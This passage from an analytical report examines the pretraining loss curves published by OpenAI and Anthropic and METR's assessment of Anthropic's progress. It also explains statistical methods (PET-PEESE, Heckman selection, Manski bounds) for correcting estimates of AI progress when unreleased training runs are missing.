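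Future losses could also help show whether OpenAI was catching up after a delay. If it was, the annual fall in loss should eventually shrink to roughly 0.041, the average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas a lasting acceleration would keep it near 0.156. A slowdown in 2027 would not prove that OpenAI had been catching up, because companies may also slow down on purpose. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next frontier model, to allow more time for security and alignment research.

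Other companies' records can already be used to test whether OpenAI's trouble was its own. If it was, a company without such trouble should have no comparable flat period or sudden fall in loss. METR compared OpenAI's curve with Anthropic's in an update to Cotra and Denain's analysis, which Techkoll summarises. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The contrast in the earlier years supports gw's view. Anthropic's acceleration, if real, suggests that something besides OpenAI's repairs also contributed.

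### Anthropic's record

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. It runs from Claude 1, released in March 2023, to Claude Fable 5.2, and includes three internal models from August, September and November 2026. Kaplan confirmed that the one with the lowest loss is the most capable model Anthropic uses internally.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are not on the same scale. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Claude 1 has a loss of 0.313, less than half that of OpenAI's best internal model more than three years later, which would make no sense if the two losses were measured the same way. Even slopes are hard to compare directly, since a fall of 0.01 is a larger proportion of Anthropic's losses than of OpenAI's.

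Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, and Fable 5, which it released to the public in June, both have a loss of 0.250 in the records. We would expect the losses to match if Fable 5 came from further post-training of the Mythos Preview base. Two separate runs could also reach the same loss, but the match makes it more likely that the public eventually received the model from the original run, with added safeguards.

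Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all have a loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. SemiAnalysis said Anthropic had improved the second, released in October 2024, with the help of the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus. The unchanged loss is consistent with that claim, because Opus reportedly contributed to post-training, but it is equally consistent with ordinary progress in reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Opus is apparently not on the chart, since the only unreleased models there date from the second half of 2026.

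#### Released and unreleased models compared

Anthropic's figures show how much an outsider misses by looking only at released models. For each month with an internal model, the table lists the released model that had the lowest loss at the time.

| Month (2026) | Best released model | Its loss | Its AECI | Internal model's loss | Internal model's AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
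| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The internal models were ahead by 0.010 to 0.012 in loss in each comparison, and loss fell at a similar rate in both series. On this measure, leaving out the unreleased models makes Anthropic look about three months behind its actual position but hardly changes its apparent rate of progress. On AECI, the gap grew from 1.2 points to 6.9, so someone who saw only released models would also have underestimated the rate. Each series has only three data points, too few to show whether the two measures will keep differing in this way. The August model had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower on AECI, perhaps because Anthropic had not finished its post-training.

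Mixing announced and internal models in one series can create a false acceleration. The lowest loss among Anthropic's announced models fell by 0.013 between April and November, from Mythos Preview's 0.250 to Fable 5.2's 0.237. Ending the series with the November internal model gives a fall of 0.025, nearly twice as much in the same seven months. But that compares a model at the date it became available to customers with one that customers still can't use. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February, and measuring from then removes a good part of the extra speed. For the same reason, Cotra and Denain sensibly left the internal model out of their fit to OpenAI's record.

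#### Compute behind the newer Claude models

Neither company published training compute with its losses, but Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. GPT-4.5, which critics had taken as a sign of the limits of scale, used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by one outside estimate, so these Claude models probably used less than a quarter as much.

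Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports his view that a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, although it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, Anthropic's falling loss is very weak evidence about returns to scale, because it reflects what the company learned to do with a given amount of compute. A chart of loss by date can't separate that learning from the effect of larger runs.

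### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A month before Kaplan's post, METR had published a study of the same company based on test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, conducted about fifteen interviews with researchers, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

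The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR's data included several models that Anthropic had not released, but outsiders could also see the acceleration, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread to which its pseudonymous author added a comment on METR's findings. The ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses public models, also has a break for Anthropic in late 2025, after which scores rise about twice as fast. The data are sparse and noisy, but the main result does not seem to depend on access to unreleased models.

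dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways, one of them with public models only. Two of the unreleased models shared dates with public ones and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay takes them to be versions of the same pretrained models. Adding near-duplicates like these makes a dataset look larger without telling anyone much about hidden runs.

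The choice of model sizes to include seems to matter more. Anthropic introduced Mythos as a size above Opus, and dprkay suspects that this caused a one-off jump in scores. If the trend line allows for a jump, the rate afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier rate. GPT-4.5 presents the same problem, because a series of flagship models reflects both steady progress and decisions to sell a larger or smaller model.

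The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute, though neither METR nor nostalgebraist attributes it to larger pretraining runs. METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores had a similar break in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and suggests that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

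Readers can't check METR's reasoning in full because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its conclusions, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

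This arrangement gives the public an independent judgment but not the data behind it. That is better than a company's own summary, since METR saw material that Anthropic would not have chosen to publish. But outsiders can't use the judgment to answer other questions, such as how many large runs failed. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had no inside information but suspected that the full report contained Anthropic's pretraining losses. If he was right, METR had seen a version of the curve that Anthropic published a month later.

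### Weaknesses in the loss figures

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, according to Mowshowitz. Small differences, such as the 0.002 between o1 and o3, may therefore be due to chance. The fall from 0.876 to 0.761 is much harder to attribute to chance, because the test set was the same for every model, so an unusually easy or hard sample would have affected them all.

A change of tokenizer could distort the early part of OpenAI's curve. GPT-4o has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4, so it splits the same text into fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If, for illustration, the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token would correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. GPT-4o would then be a real improvement on GPT-4, despite the apparent lack of progress. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The change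 would not affect the steep fall in 2026 if the later models kept GPT-4o's tokenizer.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. One of his concerns is that developers now train their models on more code, so a test made of code exaggerates their general progress. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 openly available reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He measured the loss of their base models on code, web pages and other text written after their training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his results hardly changed when he switched between them.

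That correlation is reassuring, but it does not rule out a distortion in OpenAI's loss record. Ivanov's models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and across so wide a range, larger models tend to do better on any kind of text. The correlation could therefore be high even if a single company's shift towards code had lowered its loss on code far more than on other text. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the same models' losses on a fixed sample of ordinary prose.

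Ivanov also found that among models whose base had the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. Loss records are therefore a good way to tell whether a hidden or disappointing run improved the base model, but not whether it would have made a good product.

The loss figures also depend on training choices that have little to do with a model's quality. Kaplan points out that a developer can change the loss by adjusting how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other objectives, or using test text in an unfamiliar format. A worse loss does the developer almost no harm, because customers pay for the finished product. This may matter more in future, since Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss. A company close to such a limit would have a reason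 to make its loss look worse, and later records could then understate progress.

Both companies also chose which of their own models to show, and published while arguing over how to set such limits. The unreleased models they included were all recent and better than any they were selling. An old run whose loss was far above its forecast would be more useful for judging the risks of scaling, but publishing it would be more embarrassing and could show rivals which methods to avoid.

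## How far statistical methods can correct for missing runs

Companies decide which scores and losses to publish, so any correction for missing runs has to start from a filtered sample. Researchers in medicine and economics have developed several methods for this problem over decades. Each method needs either some information about the missing cases or an assumption in its place.

### Selection in studies of public models

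Liu and colleagues studied how much particular design choices raise test scores in 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, after allowing for model size and the amount of training data. To check for publication bias, they estimated the effect of each choice separately on about six tests, then applied a correction called PET-PEESE.

The correction, described below, accounts for noisy estimates being more likely to look impressive by chance. After the correction, three design choices still had clear benefits.

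| Design choice | What it does | Corrected gain in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | Encode the order of tokens | 1.5 points (0.9 to 2.2) |
| RMSNorm | Rescales signals inside the network | 2.3 points (0.9 to 3.8) |
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory when the model looks back at earlier tokens | 3.4 points (0.6 to 6.3) |

Most of the other seven choices may have no effect. Liu and colleagues concluded that such choices matter less than scale and the mix of training data. In a standard test, noisier estimates also differed systematically from more precise ones for five of the ten choices, a common sign of publication bias.

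This correction adjusts for noisy tests, not for missing models, because the roughly six estimates for each design choice come from different tests of the same models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't cover designs that nobody trained or reported. They also expect that developers are somewhat selective about which models they make openly available, and they had few models above 50 billion parameters, where missing runs matter most.

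In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues described how they selected systems for their dataset on training compute, but they did not correct for the effects of that selection. A system had to present experimental results, advance the state of the art, and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. For systems from 2020 onwards, they chose partly by judgment. Abandoned runs could not qualify, and the dataset counted only the final training run of each included system.

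"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" allowed for errors in its compute estimates by repeatedly multiplying each one by a random number between a half and two and refitting the trend. This shows how much the trend depends on errors in the known points, but it can't show the effect of missing models. Compute for the largest models seemed to double every 10 months, compared with about 6 months for other models, and the paper listed "undisclosed large models" among the possible reasons for the slower growth.

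Many controlled studies don't report enough for readers to tell whether any runs are missing. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 gave a numerical scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted it, and 19 provided their analysis code. Many didn't state how many data points they used. Those that did usually used fewer than 50, though the number ranged from 4 to several hundred. With so few points, leaving out one or two disappointing runs could change the fitted curve noticeably. Li and colleagues propose a checklist for future papers. Its short version includes the number of models and their range of sizes, but not the runs that researchers trained and then left out.

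### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

The best measurements of hidden attempts come from private trials of model variants on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 of the site's anonymous comparisons between January and March 2025 and identified the developers of the unnamed models. They found that Meta had tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and they found none from academic labs.

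*The Leaderboard Illusion* is less clear about how much a developer gains by publishing only its best score. Its summary of a simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures simply reflect how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. In LMArena's own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in. LMArena also said that any developer could test variants privately, capacity permitting.

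LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation combined luck in the votes with real differences between variants. LMArena considers finding the better variant a legitimate use of a benchmark. Only the advantage from luck fades as votes accumulate.

How much luck can raise a published score depends on how precise the scores are. The two identical copies that Singh and colleagues submitted scored 17 points apart, with margins of error of about 21 points each. As LMArena pointed out, these margins overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer can still benefit from noise by publishing the higher score. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's smaller figure is for scores based on 3,000 votes, which should be more precise.

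New votes can correct a lucky score, but outsiders still can't see how many variants the developer tried. Singh and colleagues therefore recommended that LMArena permanently publish every result, including those of private variants. LMArena made a weaker promise to mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Even this label would give readers a rough idea of the number of attempts, which they don't have for pretraining runs.

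### Small-study tests

The method that Liu and colleagues used comes from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of many studies. Medical researchers use it when they have many trials of one treatment. Journals tend to publish large trials whatever they find, but small ones mainly when the result is striking. Published small trials therefore show bigger effects than large ones. The correction has three steps:

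1. Record each trial's estimated effect and its standard error.
2. Fit a line that predicts the effect from the standard error, giving more weight to precise trials.
3. Take the value of the line at a standard error of zero as the corrected effect. A steep slope is a warning that small trials with dull results may be missing.

Correcting for missing runs by fitting a line to results against their standard errors requires many estimates of the same effect, with known and varied precision. Flagship models don't provide them, because a developer usually trains only one model of a given design and size. With one run, outsiders can't measure how much luck in training affected the result. They can calculate a standard error from the number of test questions, but it doesn't measure that luck. On a test with 1,000 questions, any model that scores around 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points,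 whether or not its training went unusually well. The standard errors are then almost the same for every model, so they vary too little to fit a line.

If training compute replaced precision in the method, so that large runs were treated like large trials, the correction would remove the effect of scale along with the bias. The method assumes that the true effect is the same at every size and attributes any trend to missing studies, but that trend is what research on returns to scale tries to measure. The pattern of missing runs may also differ from that of missing trials, since the large, expensive runs are often the ones that disappear.

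### Heckman's selection model

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated selection as a variable missing from the analysis. In the release-bar model earlier in this report, the average released score is too high by σλ, where σ is the spread of luck between runs and λ depends on the chance of release. If analysts can estimate λ for each model, they can include it in an ordinary regression. For AI models, the method would work like this:

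1. List all finished runs, released or not, with their compute and anything else that might affect release.
2. Use the list to estimate each run's chance of release.
3. Convert that chance into λ for each released run.
4. Fit the released scores to compute and λ together. The coefficient on compute is then the corrected return to scale.

The first step of Heckman's correction needs information that outsiders don't have. Heckman applied the method to women's work. In such studies, analysts don't know what people without jobs could earn, but a survey can still record their age and education. No comparable survey covers hidden training runs.

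The analysis also needs a variable that affects release but not quality. Without one, the method can separate the effect of compute from that of λ only through the curvature of λ, which is often almost a straight line. When the bar is zero, one and two standard deviations above the expected score, λ is 0.80, 1.53 and 2.37. If the bar's height relative to the expected score changes steadily with compute, λ changes almost linearly with compute, and a small sample isn't enough to tell which of them changed the scores.

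A shortage of chips for serving users is one candidate, because it could make a developer hold back a finished model that it would otherwise have sold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 90% of their models when chips are plentiful and 50% during a shortage. Released models of the same size average 61 points when chips are plentiful and 64 during the shortage. If the shortage did not affect quality, the 3-point difference must come from stricter selection. The values of λ for the two release rates are 0.195 and 0.798, so each unit of λ adds 3 / 0.603, or about 5 points, to the average. Subtracting 5λ from each period's average gives 60 for all finished models in both periods.

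This method is flawed because a chip shortage probably does affect quality. The same chips can serve users, run experiments or post-train a model, so a developer short of them may produce worse models as well as release fewer. If the shortage lowered quality by 2 points in this example, released models would average 62 instead of 64. The method would then estimate each unit of λ at only 1.7 points, a third of the true figure. A shortage can also change which runs take place. Sevilla and colleagues listed the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 as another possible reason for the slower growth in compute among the largest models.

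Government restrictions on releases are another candidate, but they also depend on quality, because governments are likely to restrict the most capable models first. The standard version of Heckman's method also assumes that better models are either consistently more likely or consistently less likely to be released. But OpenAI has held back both a weak model, Arrakis, and a strong one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Correcting a sample that is missing both kinds of model requires a more complicated method and more data.

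### Worst-case bounds

Economists can also calculate the lowest and highest averages consistent with the data, without guessing why cases are missing. Charles Manski has developed this approach since the late 1980s. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises researchers for "incredible certitude", meaning precise conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions. Weaker assumptions give a range rather than a single number, but more people can accept the result. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes how researchers usually start with the data alone, then add assumptions and report how much each one narrows the range.

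Suppose developers trained twelve successors to earlier models, released eight and hid four. The eight gained 12 points on average over their predecessors, a total of 96. If each predecessor scored 60 on a test marked out of 100, a hidden successor could in principle have lost 60 points or gained 40. The average gain over all twelve then lies between

(96 − 4 × 60) / 12 = −12

and

(96 + 4 × 40) / 12 = 21.3

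The range is 33.3 points wide because one third of the runs are missing and each missing result could fall anywhere on a 100-point scale. This is too wide to show whether successors improved at all. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953, but gave them up because they were often so conservative.

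An assumption about the hidden runs makes the range more useful. Suppose leaks and company statements make it reasonable to believe that each of the four gained between 0 and 8 points. The average then lies between

(96 + 4 × 0) / 12 = 8

and

(96 + 4 × 8) / 12 = 10.7

So the released models' average gain of 12 points is too high by between 1.3 and 4 points. This conclusion depends only on the number of unreleased models and the assumption that each gained between 0 and 8 points. It does not assume that gains follow a bell curve or rely on a theory of release decisions. But if developers might have withheld some of the four for safety, and each could have gained as much as 20 points, the upper limit on the average for all the models rises to 14.7, and the released average might be too low.

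The range also depends on how many runs are hidden, which outsiders seldom know. The figures in the table are still based on an assumed gain of between 0 and 8 points for each hidden run.

| Hidden runs | Lowest possible average gain | Highest possible average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 9.3 |

If there could be anywhere from 0 to 16 hidden runs, the average could be anywhere from 4 to 12 points, a range three times as wide as the one for exactly four hidden runs. With no limit on the number, the average could be anywhere from just above 0 to 12. Spending figures can supply a limit, such as the 11 runs calculated earlier from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which would give a range of 5.1 to 12 in this example.

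The number of hidden runs has an even more direct effect on the estimated chance of success. If success means a gain of at least 10 points, and all eight released models succeeded but no hidden run did, the success rate is 67% with four hidden runs and 33% with sixteen. The best result is the same in both cases because it comes from a released model.

To estimate returns to scale, outsiders also need to know how much compute each model used. Suppose they know only that each of the twelve successors used 5 to 20 times as much as its predecessor. An average gain of 8 to 10.7 points then corresponds to 6.1 to 15.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. In this example, uncertainty about compute widens the range more than the four missing results do.

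### The facts that would narrow the bounds most

Companies could narrow these ranges a great deal without publishing their models or methods. Four facts would be enough to answer most of the questions about missing runs:

- the number of runs above a stated amount of training compute, including abandoned and shelved ones
- the loss that the developer forecast for each run before it began
- the loss that the run achieved
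- the reason the developer stopped the run or did not release the model

The count of training runs would remove the largest uncertainty in the table. It would need a clear rule for restarts, because otherwise a company could report three failed attempts as one long run. The compute threshold would have to rise over time to keep ordinary experiments out of the count.

The forecast and achieved losses would replace a guess such as "between 0 and 8 points" with a measurement. They would also partly solve the problem of secret compute. A forecast already accounts for the run's planned size, so outsiders could see whether scale had brought the expected improvement without knowing the number of operations. For an abandoned run, the company would need to give the forecast for the point at which the run stopped. The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 contain achieved losses,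 but no forecasts or count of failed runs.

Knowing why the company stopped a run would help outsiders interpret any gap. Suppose the eight released models and three of the four hidden ones had losses close to their forecasts, and the company withheld those three because they cost too much to serve. If the fourth had a loss 5% above its forecast and the company had traced this to a bug, the hidden runs would be little evidence that returns to scale had fallen. The evidence would be much stronger if all four had losses 5% above their forecasts and the company had found no fault. But a company has an interest in blaming a bug, so it would also need to publish a test of the fix.

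A company worried about its rivals could report only the percentage by which each run's loss differed from its forecast. This would reveal less about the company's position but still give outsiders most of what they need to judge returns to scale. An independent auditor could take each forecast before the run began, so the company couldn't change it later, and could check the reported number of runs against records of chip use.
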